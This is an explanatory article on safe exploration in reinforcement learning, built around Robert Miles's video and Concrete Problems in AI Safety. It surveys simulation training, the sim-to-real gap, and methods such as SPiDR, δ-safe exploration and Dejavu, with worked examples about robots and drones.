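# Training AI in simulation first, and the safe exploration problem

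## Robert Miles's argument and the paper behind it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. During training, it will sometimes take actions whose results it cannot predict, and outside a video game some of those results are expensive or permanent. The safe exploration problem is how a system can learn by trying things without doing harm that outweighs what it learns. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives two examples of such harm: driving a mobile robot into a ditch, and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss.

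A common answer is to let the system make its mistakes in a simulator, a program that imitates the real environment, and to deploy it only afterwards. Robert Miles is a science communicator who makes YouTube videos about AI safety and was a guest on Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). He weighs this answer in his 2018 video "Safe Exploration", part 6 of a series on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper sets out five research problems about accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend, including safe exploration.

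### Exploration and the simplest rule for it

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. At each step, the network takes in a description of the current situation (the state) and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward over a whole run.

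At every step the system can exploit, taking the action that looks best on the evidence so far, or explore, taking another action to find out what it does. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) illustrate the choice with oil drilling, where a company can drill at the best location it knows or try a new one. A system that only exploits may settle on the first thing that works tolerably well and never find anything better. So nearly all reinforcement learning includes some exploration, and the designer has to decide how the system does it.

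The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. At each step, with a small probability epsilon (ε), the system picks one of its available actions at random, each equally likely. The rest of the time it picks the action that currently looks best.

An invented example shows what this means for safety. Suppose a system has 20 possible actions, one of them harmful, and ε is 5%. Suppose also that the harmful action never looks best, so the system takes it only by chance. The probability of harm at any one step is then

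0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

That sounds small. But the system takes many steps, and the probability of at least one harmful act over 1,000 of them is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)^1000 ≈ 0.92, or about 92%.

On average, the system will do the harmful thing two or three times. Lowering ε to 1% reduces the chance of it happening at least once in 1,000 steps to about 39%, but over 10,000 steps the chance is above 99%. The system also learns more slowly because it explores less.

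Experience does not fix this either. Suppose the system takes the harmful action once, receives a terrible reward and learns that the action is bad. It will no longer pick that action as its best guess, but its random choices don't depend on its best guess, so it still has the same 0.25% chance of taking the action at each step for as long as ε stays at 5%. Designers usually shrink ε as training proceeds, partly for this reason, but the system still acts randomly most often early in training, when it knows least.

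### Robots in the water

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration with real learning algorithms in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their team, mostly at DeepMind, built a set of small test environments, each a grid of at most ten squares by ten that isolates one safety problem. In the safe exploration environment, a robot has to cross an island to a goal square. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode (one attempt, of at most 100 steps) ends.

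At every step, the robot receives a reading of its distance to the nearest water, counted in squares. The safety constraint is that this distance must stay above zero while the robot seeks reward, both during learning and afterwards.

The researchers tried two standard algorithms of the time, Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow used the epsilon-greedy rule, starting with entirely random moves and steadily reducing the random share to 1% over the first 900,000 steps. A2C has no separate exploration rule. Its network outputs a probability for each action, and a term in the training objective stops those probabilities from settling too early. The team trained each algorithm for a million steps, repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs.

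Both algorithms learned to cross the island, but both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither used the distance reading, because neither had a mechanism for handling a constraint.

The result shows that a finished policy can be good at avoiding water even when the agent entered the water during training. Anyone who looked only at the final scores would have called both algorithms a success. The test was arguably unfair, since Leike and colleagues themselves say that nobody had designed these algorithms for such problems.

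The hundred accidents did no lasting damage, because each new episode began with an intact robot on dry land. The gridworld is a simulator, and if the real island were exactly like it, a developer could train a policy in the gridworld, copy it into a real robot and never lose a machine. The experiment therefore illustrates both the danger of learning by trial and error in reality and the appeal of doing it in simulation.

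### Section 6 of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The sixth section of the paper that Miles's series follows had given the general account of the problem a year earlier. Amodei and colleagues begin by contrasting toy environments with the real world. In an Atari game, a bad move can at worst lose some points or a life. In the real world, a bad action may destroy the system or trap it in a state it cannot leave, and it may also damage other things. A robot helicopter can fly into the ground, and a system that controls an industrial plant can cause serious trouble. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

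Common exploration rules don't distinguish between these two experiments. Epsilon-greedy explores at random. Another rule, R-max, treats any action the system has not explored as though it led to an excellent result, so the system tries it. In the invented example above, an epsilon-greedy system had a 92% chance of taking the harmful action within 1,000 steps. An R-max system would seek out the harmful action because it had not tried it yet.

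More sophisticated exploration could be even worse. Some methods commit the system to one consistent plan for a long stretch, since a single random step seldom leads anywhere new. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a bad plan carried out coherently may do more harm than random acts. For example, random inputs to a helicopter's controls may partly cancel out, while a sustained plan to explore low altitudes takes the helicopter all the way down. The paper offers no experiment to support this, and how often it happens must depend on the environment. Still, better exploration methods may improve learning without making exploration any safer.

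The obvious remedy is to forbid the dangerous actions, and in practice this often works. A programmer can write a fixed routine that takes over from the policy whenever the helicopter is too close to the ground and spins the propellers to gain height. But somebody has to think of each danger beforehand, which is feasible when only a few things can go wrong. For a system that runs a power grid or takes part in a search-and-rescue operation, the list of possible failures could be very long, and prohibitions don't prevent failures that nobody thought to list.

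Yet it often takes very little knowledge to see which experiments are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or buy a book about tigers, and one need know almost nothing about tigers to pick the safer option. Amodei and colleagues describe six lines of research that might give a learning system something like this judgement:

- Risk-sensitive criteria: train the system to do well in the worst case, or to keep very bad results rare, instead of maximising average reward.
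- Demonstrations: start from recordings of an expert doing the task, so that the system has less to find out for itself and need not stray far from what the expert did.
- Simulated exploration: let the system make its mistakes in a simulator, then have it act more cautiously in reality.
- Bounded exploration: let it try anything it likes inside limits where the worst outcome is small or can be undone, as with a quadcopter flying well above the ground.
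- Trusted policy oversight: allow only those actions from which a second, trusted policy could recover, such as a dive that it could still pull out of.
- Human oversight: have the system ask a person before it does anything risky, which becomes impractical if the questions come too often or too fast.

In most of these, knowledge about danger comes from an expert, a model of the environment, a person on call or an engineer who knows that the air above a certain height is safe, rather than from the system's own accidents. A simulator is another such source, and it helps to the extent that it represents the dangers accurately.

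The paper briefly argues that the more exploration a system does in a simulator, the fewer opportunities it has for catastrophe in the real world. It adds that "it will probably always be necessary to do some real-world exploration", because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. This is a judgement, and the paper gives no measurements to support it.

They do suggest that a system could learn in the simulator what danger looks like, as well as how to do the task, and use that knowledge to explore more conservatively in reality. They also see an open problem in how systems that alternate between learning and deployment can safely update a policy when some of the experience is real and the rest comes from a simulator that gets the consequences slightly wrong.

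### The argument in Miles's video

The 2018 video puts this material into a line of reasoning that runs roughly as follows.

1. A system that learns for itself has to learn by trial and error.
2. Trial and error can be dangerous.
3. Simulation and bounded exploration both reduce the danger.
4. A simulator always differs from reality in some respects.
5. So some risky exploration is left over for deployment.

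Miles defends the first two steps in a later video for the YouTube channel Computerphile. According to VoiceTube's subtitles, he calls the difficulty fundamental, since the only way to learn is by "trying things that you're not sure about". He also says that standard reinforcement learning systems do a huge number of unsafe things while learning, which is what happened on the island.

The first step is a little too strong. Amodei and colleagues say that good demonstrations might remove the need for exploration in some cases, because a system that can copy an expert does not have to find the right behaviour by trial and error. The step holds best for tasks where nobody can show the system what to do, or where its developers want it to do better than the experts it copies.

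For the third step, the case for simulation is strongest where even one accident is unacceptable. Miles made this point in 2017, in an earlier Computerphile video about the same paper. He said there are things one does not want a system to try "even once", according to VoiceTube's subtitles. The conversation then turned to the film *WarGames*, in which a computer simulates every possible nuclear war. A rule that lets a system learn from its first mistake is not enough in such cases, and neither is a low accident rate. The system must either never perform the experiment or perform it only where a mistake has no real consequences.

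The argument depends mostly on the step from 4 to 5, which is looser than it looks. We cannot infer how much danger remains just because a simulator differs from reality. Very little may remain if the differences are in the colour of the walls, but a great deal might if they are in how the ground behaves under a robot's feet. The conclusion also depends on whether the developer lets the policy keep learning after deployment. If so, the policy will keep exploring, and the argument applies directly. A frozen policy, which stops learning when it goes into service, does not take actions in order to find things out. It can still do harm in a situation it never met in training, but Amodei and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, called distributional shift.

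Freezing the policy therefore changes the kind of accident without necessarily making accidents rarer. In another of the DeepMind gridworlds, the lava world, a system learns to reach a goal by crossing a bridge over a lake of lava. Leike and colleagues then tested the trained systems in a second world that was identical except that the bridge had moved by one square. A system gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step, so one that crosses directly scores well above zero. In the second world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. In some runs the system went straight at the lava, and in others it pushed against the same wall until time ran out. Both algorithms had trained on only one layout, however, and the researchers point out that training on many variants of the lava world would have made the test much less demanding.

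## Training in simulation: what it prevents and what it misses

Miles's worry about leftover exploration applies to a policy that keeps learning after deployment. If the policy is frozen, the danger is that it will make mistakes in conditions that the simulator left out or misrepresented.

These dangers call for different precautions. A policy that explores at random has accidents at random moments, and their number grows with the number of steps it takes. A frozen policy tends to make the same mistake whenever it meets the same conditions. If it misjudges wet floors, every robot that runs a copy will misjudge them, and the first crash won't correct the error. But a developer can test a frozen policy before release and expect the results to hold as long as conditions stay the same, whereas a policy that is still learning may change after the test.

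Some systems fall in between. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) describes a policy that takes an estimate of what kind of environment it is in as an extra input. A second network computes this estimate from recent experience. The system acts cautiously while the estimate is poor and accepts more risk as the estimate improves. It therefore adapts to reality without retraining, though presumably only to the kinds of variation its simulators contained.

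### How well simulation can work

A fall in a simulator damages nothing and takes almost no time. Robotics researchers can now run 200 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics card, as in *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025). A physical robot taking 50 steps a second would need 46 days of continuous operation to match that, and it would break a lot of things.

The most impressive evidence that the results carry over is Ace, a table tennis robot. Its control system was "trained entirely in simulation" by reinforcement learning, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*. heise's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who have over ten years' experience and train about 20 hours a week. Between February and April 2026 it won matches against seven ranked professionals under official rules.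 One was Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). Human opponents look for shots that the robot can't return, so these matches are a demanding test of whether a policy copes with unscripted conditions.

Training in simulation can also work well for more ordinary tasks. In *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026), a small feasibility study, a robot-arm policy trained entirely in simulation, with no real-world trial and error, succeeded in 21 of 24 real trials, even though the objects were arranged substantially differently than in training. In two of the successes, the arm missed its first grasp and recovered.

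How well a policy transfers depends heavily on the robot. *RESET* (2026) developed control programs through repeated simulated trials and ran them unchanged on four physical robots. The three robots with fixed bases succeeded in 210 of 240 trials (88%). The fourth, a humanoid, succeeded in 13 of 40 (33%), compared with 84% on the same tasks in simulation.

Simulations also tend to overstate how well policies perform. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares five robot-arm policies on the same 45 layouts in simulation and in reality. The policies ranked in the same order in both, but every one scored higher in simulation. The ranking is enough for choosing between policies, but to judge safety, a developer usually needs the actual accident rate, which a simulator with this bias would underestimate.

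### Where the sim-to-real gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the causes of differences between simulation and reality. The simplest is a wrong parameter, such as a value for friction or mass that somebody measured badly or that no longer matches the real system.

Other errors come from effects that nobody modelled, such as frames bending, motors heating up and joints wearing. Few simulators include the drop in a battery's voltage under load and as it ages, which weakens the motors. A policy that relies on full power for a quick movement may not get it on the real robot.

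Timing and sensing add further errors. Most simulated motors respond instantly, while real ones lag behind their commands. Many simulators imitate sensor noise by adding random errors of a constant size, but real errors vary with lighting, movement and the surface in view, and one bad reading often follows another. Safety measures can also widen the gap between simulation and reality. Engineers often give a real robot virtual walls that it may not cross but leave them out of the simulator, so the policy has never been stopped by one during training.

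Training can make a simulator's errors more harmful because it favours whatever earns the most reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Suppose a simulated foot grips the ground slightly too well at one odd angle. A policy may learn to walk at that angle and score very well in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a policy to a real robot can endanger the robot and people nearby.

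However, they distinguish the gap between the simulator and the real world from the gap in how well a policy performs in each. A simulator can be wrong about many things that don't affect the task, and a policy can tolerate some error in the things that do. The danger that remains at deployment depends on the performance gap.

### How much a small error can cost

The simulation lemma, a standard result, limits how much performance in simulation and in reality can differ. Suppose each step has a penalty between 0 and C, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually add up these penalties using a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a penalty t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which would take a collision at every step forever.

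Let ε be the model error per step, measured as total variation. This is the most by which the simulator's probability for any set of outcomes of one step can differ from the true probability. Then the policy's expected total cost in reality differs from its expected total cost in simulation by at most

γ·ε·C / (1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a wrong step can spoil everything after it, and the other because a wrong step can happen at any time.

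With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and C = 1, the bound is 99. So even if a simulator is never wrong by more than one percentage point and predicts no collisions, the bound still allows a total cost of 99 out of a possible 100.

Some of this comes from looseness in the usual proof, which counts the same probability of going wrong more than once, as Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Their corrected formula gives about 50 for the same numbers, and they prove that no smaller bound is possible by constructing a case that reaches it. Restated in terms of costs, their case has a robot that never breaks down in simulation but in reality has a 1% chance at each step of entering a state it cannot leave, where every later step costs 1. The total cost is 0 in simulation and about 50 in reality. To get the bound below 1, the developer would need an ε of about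 0.0001.

This example is a worst case because it assumes that the simulator's errors all point in the harmful direction and lead to an irreversible outcome. Most errors aren't like that, which is how Ace can win matches. But the example suggests that a simulator's average accuracy is a poor measure of safety, because one small error about an irreversible event can matter more than large errors about everything else.

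### A wet floor

For example, a robot might drive towards a wall at 4 m/s. Its reward favours speed, so in simulation it has learned to brake as late as it safely can, 1.2 m from the wall. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and floor, and g is 9.81 m/s². With the simulator's friction of 0.8, it stops in 1.02 m. The real floor is wet and has a friction of 0.4, so the robot needs 2.04 m and hits the wall at about 2.6 m/s.

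The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the developer varies the simulator's properties during training so that the policy has to cope with a range of them. Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to some of the best-known results in robotics, including champion-level drone racing. Suppose the developer varies friction between 0.5 and 0.9. The policy must now stop even on the most slippery floor in that range, so it learns to brake at about 1.7 m. This still fails on the wet floor. Extending the range down to 0.3 works, but the robot then brakes at about 2.7 m on every floor.

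| Friction in training | Braking distance from wall | Dry floor (0.8) | Wet floor (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 1.2 m | stops 0.2 m short | hits at 2.6 m/s |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.7 m | stops 0.7 m short | hits at 1.6 m/s |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 2.7 m | stops 1.7 m short | stops 0.7 m short |

Domain randomisation therefore helps only if somebody chooses a range that includes the real floor. Lists of forbidden actions have a similar weakness. A wide range also makes the robot slow on floors where caution is unnecessary. A policy like Han and Feng's could do better by estimating the friction and braking accordingly, but it would need some experience of the floor first. It could get that experience through a small, safe experiment in the real world, tapping the brakes far from the wall.

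### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Domain randomisation can be unsafe even when every simulator is close to reality. In an example from As and colleagues, a policy chooses between two actions, and the one that earns more reward also leads more often to a costly state. Every simulator slightly underestimates how often this happens. The rewarding action's simulated cost is exactly at the permitted limit, so the policy takes it, and its real cost exceeds the limit. Making the simulators more accurate reduces the excess but doesn't remove it.

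Their method, SPiDR, adds a margin where the simulators are least reliable. At each training step, it works as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action in one simulator.
2. Several other simulators, each with different random properties, predict the result of the same action from the same state.
3. The algorithm measures how much the predictions vary.
4. It multiplies the variance by a weight and adds the result to the action's cost.

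The developer then trains the policy to earn reward while keeping this inflated cost below the limit. The policy learns to avoid situations where the predictions diverge, such as when a four-legged robot is about to stumble.

The paper's main theorem assumes an ideal penalty that, for every state and action, is at least as large as the extra cost that the worst simulator's error could produce there. With this penalty, any policy that respects the safety constraint in the penalised simulation also respects it in reality. But calculating the ideal penalty requires knowing how the real world behaves, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute.

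The SPiDR paper, by As and colleagues, tested the method on two real robots: a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot (ten trials per policy). The car had to reach a goal past obstacles. The Go1 had to follow movement commands without bending any joint too near its limit, which can make its legs strike each other. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but badly violated it on both real robots. Policies trained with SPiDR met it on both, and on the car they also did better at the task because they drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the goal.

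With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an earlier method for robust safe learning, it followed its commands in 12% of trials (± 4.8 points) and fell in the rest. The comparison somewhat overstates SPiDR's advantage because RAMU was trained in a single simulator without domain randomisation, which As and colleagues suggest is the main reason it failed.

Simpler fixes did not work on the car. In simulated tests, the team widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but policies trained with domain randomisation still broke the constraint. Training with a stricter cost limit, even zero, reduced the cost on the real car but not by enough. Across three simulated tasks, SPiDR needed only eight simulators to keep the policy safe, and using up to 32 added little training time.

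A serious problem remains if all the simulators share an error. Their predictions will then agree but be wrong, and the penalty will be small where it should be large. Suppose the robot in the braking example has a delay of 0.1 seconds between the command and the brakes, and no simulator includes it. Varying the friction won't reveal the delay. The robot travels an extra 0.4 m before it starts to slow down, so even on the dry floor it needs 1.42 m to stop and hits the wall.

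To connect disagreement among the simulators to the real error, As and colleagues assume that reality lies close to the family of simulators. Their bound includes a separate term for the remaining mismatch, which does not shrink as the developer adds simulators. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about the simulators' quality, which is itself in doubt.

In a more encouraging experiment, they trained a simulated car on a simple model of its motion and tested it on a more realistic one, with tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour that the training model lacked. SPiDR was the only method they tried that met the constraint, plausibly because caution about one error often protects against others. At 3 m/s instead of 4, the robot would stop in 0.87 m on the dry floor with delayed brakes, and in 1.15 m on the wet floor without the delay. But the theorem does not guarantee this protection.

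The developer also has to choose the weight on the penalty. For the real robot, As and colleagues started with a large penalty weight and reduced it until the measured cost came close to the limit. The first real run is safe only if the initial weight is large enough, which the developer has to judge from knowledge of the robot and the simulator.

### Learning about danger without visiting it

All of these methods need a simulator and a written definition of what counts as unsafe. For many tasks, people have neither. ReQueST, introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), was an early attempt to learn both. It first trains a neural network on recorded behaviour to predict what happens after each action, and this network serves as the simulator. A second network learns to predict how a person would judge behaviour. To train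 it, the algorithm uses the simulator to generate four kinds of behaviour for the person to judge: behaviour whose score is uncertain, behaviour predicted to be very good, behaviour predicted to be very bad, and behaviour unlike anything shown before. The system acts in the real environment only after this training, by planning ahead with both networks.

Imagined examples of very bad behaviour matter most for safe exploration, because a person can label an imagined crash without anyone having one. In a two-dimensional navigation task with a trap, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the system trained with it never entered the trap. Systems trained with older methods failed 75% of the time. The researchers designed the task to expose this difference by placing the trap far from the start in training and close to it in the test. They also used a program in place of a human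 judge.

To train the learned simulator, the researchers recorded random behaviour, which can itself lead to unsafe states. They argued that one set of recordings could serve many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations by experts could replace the random behaviour.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the second option with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional virtual arena while trying not to fall off its edge, and another 10 hours scoring imagined behaviour. The resulting ReQueST system collected two of the three apples in the arena on average. An ordinary reinforcement learning system collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge over 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and all the remaining ones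 were contractors' mistakes.

So people did the exploring that the system would otherwise have done, which works only where they can explore safely. Rahtz and colleagues note that few people could safely explore a helicopter's controls. Some dangers also have no warning signs for a person to label. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor looks safe until it lets go of the cup.

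## Limiting what the system may try in the real world

A robot can learn what its simulator left out only by acting in the real world. Bounded exploration makes this safer by keeping the robot within limits where mistakes do little harm. The developer has to work out those limits, and the robot learns nothing about what is beyond them.

### A drone with a height limit

Suppose a learning policy flies a drone while a person stands by with a switch that hands control to an ordinary autopilot. The person needs 1.5 s to notice trouble and press it. If the policy cuts the motors, the drone falls during that time (ignoring air resistance) by

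½ × 9.81 × 1.5² ≈ 11 m,

and reaches 14.7 m/s. Suppose the autopilot can then slow it at a net 1 g, which means that the motors push up with twice the drone's weight. Stopping takes another 14.7² / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 11 m. So the policy may explore freely only above about 22 m.

The height grows with the square of the reaction time. A person who takes 3 s to react would need 88 m, while an automatic monitor that reacts in 0.1 s would need only 10 cm. A monitor is therefore much better than a person wherever a program can be written to recognise trouble.

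But 22 m is enough only if the policy can do nothing worse than let the drone fall. If the drone is upside down, its motors push it towards the ground, so it accelerates downwards at 3 g and needs about 132 m of height, even if the autopilot could turn it upright instantly. To keep the limit at 22 m, the developer also has to stop the policy from flying upside down or diving under power, so the policy learns less.

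A drone kept above 22 m also never learns to land. The developer could leave landing to the autopilot, train it in simulation and accept the sim-to-real gap, or find a second range of heights where mistakes do little damage. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes how novice pilots of model helicopters use such a range. They lift off by a few centimetres and set the machine down again, staying low enough that it would land safely if they switched it off. A drone that falls from 30 cm hits the ground at 2.4 m/s, which it will probably survive. So the policy could practise touching down below 30 cm and turning above 22 m, with the autopilot flying the drone in between. It would still get no practice at the descent from 22 m to 30 cm, where a mistake can leave too little time for a rescue.

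### Going only where the system can get back

People can work out limits by hand for a drone in open air. Moldovan and Abbeel wanted the system to work out its own limits, using the rule that it should go only to places it can return from.

Most exploration methods assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the system can eventually recover from any mistake. R-max, which sends a system towards whatever it has not tried, relies on this assumption. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot fly back to where it started after a crash.

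The formal version uses a Markov decision process, the standard model of an environment as a set of states and actions, with a probability for each result of each action. The system does not know these probabilities. It has a belief instead, which assigns a probability to each version of the environment that might be the true one. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that, when an operator recalls the system at a random time T,

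P(the return policy gets the system home from its state at time T) ≥ δ.

The probability of being able to return accounts for both chance events and the system's uncertainty about the environment. Setting the minimum probability, δ, to 0.98 limits the chance of being unable to return to at most 2%.

The definition requires a single return policy that the system could choose without knowing which version is true. Suppose a robot can enter a room through a door that locks behind it. The room has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the robot does not know which is which. Entering the room is not safe, even though a way home certainly exists, because the robot would have to guess which exit to take.

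Planning as if the average of the possible environments were real is also a mistake. For example, there may be a 50% chance that a slope is gentle enough for a rover to climb back up. Every attempt on that slope will have the same result, so the chance of returning is 50% no matter how many times the rover tries. But the averaged model treats each attempt as a separate coin toss, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds appears to be 99.9%.

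A developer can add the δ-safe constraint to any method that gives the system a bonus for trying unfamiliar things, including R-max. Finding out exactly which policies satisfy it is NP-hard, which in practice means that the computation becomes hopeless for large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. At every step, their algorithm does the following:

1. It updates the belief with the latest observations.
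2. It finds the best return policy, along with a cautious estimate of the chance of getting home from each state. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the belief is uncertain, much as SPiDR penalises disagreement between simulators.
3. It finds the exploration policy with the largest expected reward and bonus, among those whose cautious estimate is at least δ.
4. It takes one action and starts again.

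They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees. It began with a rough height map from orbit and was scored on how much it reduced its uncertainty about the heights, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of return (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
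| No constraint | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the averaged model did just as badly, even with δ set at 0.98. So the right constraint helped exploration here, although on ground without traps it could only have slowed the rover. The rover learned nearly five times as much with δ at 0.70 as at 0.98, but few people would accept a 30% chance of stranding a real one. Even a 2% risk can add up over a long mission, since the rover makes a new plan after every step.

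*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) presents a method that starts from a few points the developer knows to be safe and cautiously works outwards. It gives similar guarantees to the earlier approach with less computation.

All of this depends on the belief being right. In the Mars test, only differences in height determine whether the rover can get back. A real rover might sink into soft sand on a gentle slope, and the calculated 98% would be wrong because the model contains no sand. This is a milder form of the sim-to-real gap, because the model only has to be accurate about whether the system can return.

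A system can also do harm and still be able to return to where it started. A rover, for example, could crush an instrument and drive home. And a strict rule of reversibility would forbid useful acts that cannot be undone, such as drilling into a rock, making a surgical incision or delivering a parcel.

In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel offer two other definitions of safety that avoid this problem. One requires the expected reward to stay above a minimum, which would suit a chemical plant that has to cover its expenses while it experiments. The other requires the system to stay within states that an expert has marked as safe, such as the speeds and angles from which a helicopter would land unharmed if its controls shut down. But these definitions need a fairly good starting policy, or an expert who knows where the danger begins.

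### Learning safe movements in a crude simulator

A developer can limit which actions the system takes instead of where it goes. In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) used a simulator to learn a set of fairly safe movements, then had a real two-armed mobile robot learn its tasks using only those movements.

In the simulator, the robot earns reward for finding distinct ways to affect its surroundings, such as touching a whiteboard or pointing its camera somewhere new, rather than for completing a task. It loses reward for large or jerky movements, collisions and excessive force. Training produces a controller with five settings of four options each, or 1,024 combinations. Each combination chosen directs the robot for five seconds. A second policy then learns on the real robot which combination to choose.

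The simulator can be crude because it only has to represent roughly where things are and what the robot might hit, not how a sponge removes ink. Hu and colleagues built each of their simulators in under 20 minutes, whereas tuning a simulator until a finished policy transfers to the real world can take months.

The four tasks were wiping a mark off a whiteboard, doing the same with an obstacle in the way, pushing rubbish across a table into a tray, and sweeping rubbish into a bag held in the other hand. The robot trained for 50 minutes on each. The team compared SLAC with SERL, which learns from scratch on the real robot, and RLPD, which starts with data from simulation and keeps learning on the real robot. They also tried a policy trained in simulation with domain randomisation and used unchanged on the real robot.

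| Method | Successes in 40 trials after training | Safety violations during real training |
|---|---|---|
| SLAC | 33 | 5 |
| SERL | 0 | 45 |
| RLPD | 9 | 130 |
| Simulation only | 8 | no real training |

Four of SLAC's five violations happened in the task with the obstacle, a bin that the simulator did not contain. The simulation-only policy might have done better with a carefully tuned simulator, so its 8 successes are weak evidence of how well simulation-only training can work. Comparing SLAC with SERL and RLPD is more informative because all three methods had 50 minutes on the same robot.

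The controller stays fixed while the robot learns its task, so the robot can learn only movements that the controller can produce. Hu and colleagues suggest that finer tasks might benefit from adjusting the controller during real-world training, though this would presumably bring back some of the risk.

### Testing a policy before using it

However a developer trains a policy, somebody has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. One way to decide is to run it and count failures, but this takes many trials. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about n = 3,000. So the developer needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

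Experiments with real robots are much smaller than this. Hu and colleagues ran ten trials per task after training, and the SPiDR experiments used ten trials per policy on a four-legged robot. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%, with 95% confidence. Each trial also puts the robot at risk, because the policy may be unsafe.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, introduce a method called Dejavu that judges a new policy before it has acted in reality at all. It requires an existing policy that already operates safely, and works as follows:

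1. The developer trains a candidate policy in simulation and freezes it.
2. The existing policy carries on working in the real environment, and the developer records its actions and their costs.
3. The algorithm reweights these records to estimate what the candidate would have cost. If the candidate is twice as likely as the existing policy to take a recorded action, the costs that follow count double. The weights multiply over successive actions.
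4. The algorithm calculates an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. If the bound falls below the permitted limit, the candidate replaces the existing policy. If not, the developer collects more data or rejects it.

Each test has some chance of approving an unsafe candidate, and if that chance stayed fixed, enough tests would almost certainly approve one. Dejavu therefore sets a total risk α for the system's whole life and releases it in shrinking fractions (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) that add up to 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, the probability that any policy ever put into service exceeds the cost limit is at most α plus the chance that the initial policy was unsafe, however inaccurate the simulator is. In the experiments, this bound was 7.5% + 2.5% = 10%.

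It assumes that the real environment stays the same, that the recorded runs are independent of one another, and that the multiplied weights never exceed a known maximum. It limits only the expected cost, so a policy that passes can still have accidents. A disaster that the existing policy almost never encounters may not appear in its records.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu 20 times in each of three environments: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot finding its way past 16 hazard zones, and a four-by-four grid of frozen lake with icy squares to avoid. The "real" version of each environment was also a simulation, and they deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic. On the lake, for instance, a move succeeded 50% of the time in training but only 30–40% in the "real" version.

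Dejavu met its safety guarantee in all three environments and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR was also safe but earned less, and the researchers had to tune its penalty for each environment. HCPI, an older method that also tests candidates on existing data, was safe but hardly improved on the initial policy. CPO, which learns directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

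The theorem doesn't strictly cover these runs, because its assumption about the maximum weight didn't hold exactly. The algorithm caps the multiplied weights at the assumed maximum, which would remove nothing if the assumption held. The average share of weight that remained was 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the hazard zones and 0.98 for the lake. The missing weight makes candidates look safer than they are. The runs are still encouraging evidence that Dejavu works in practice.

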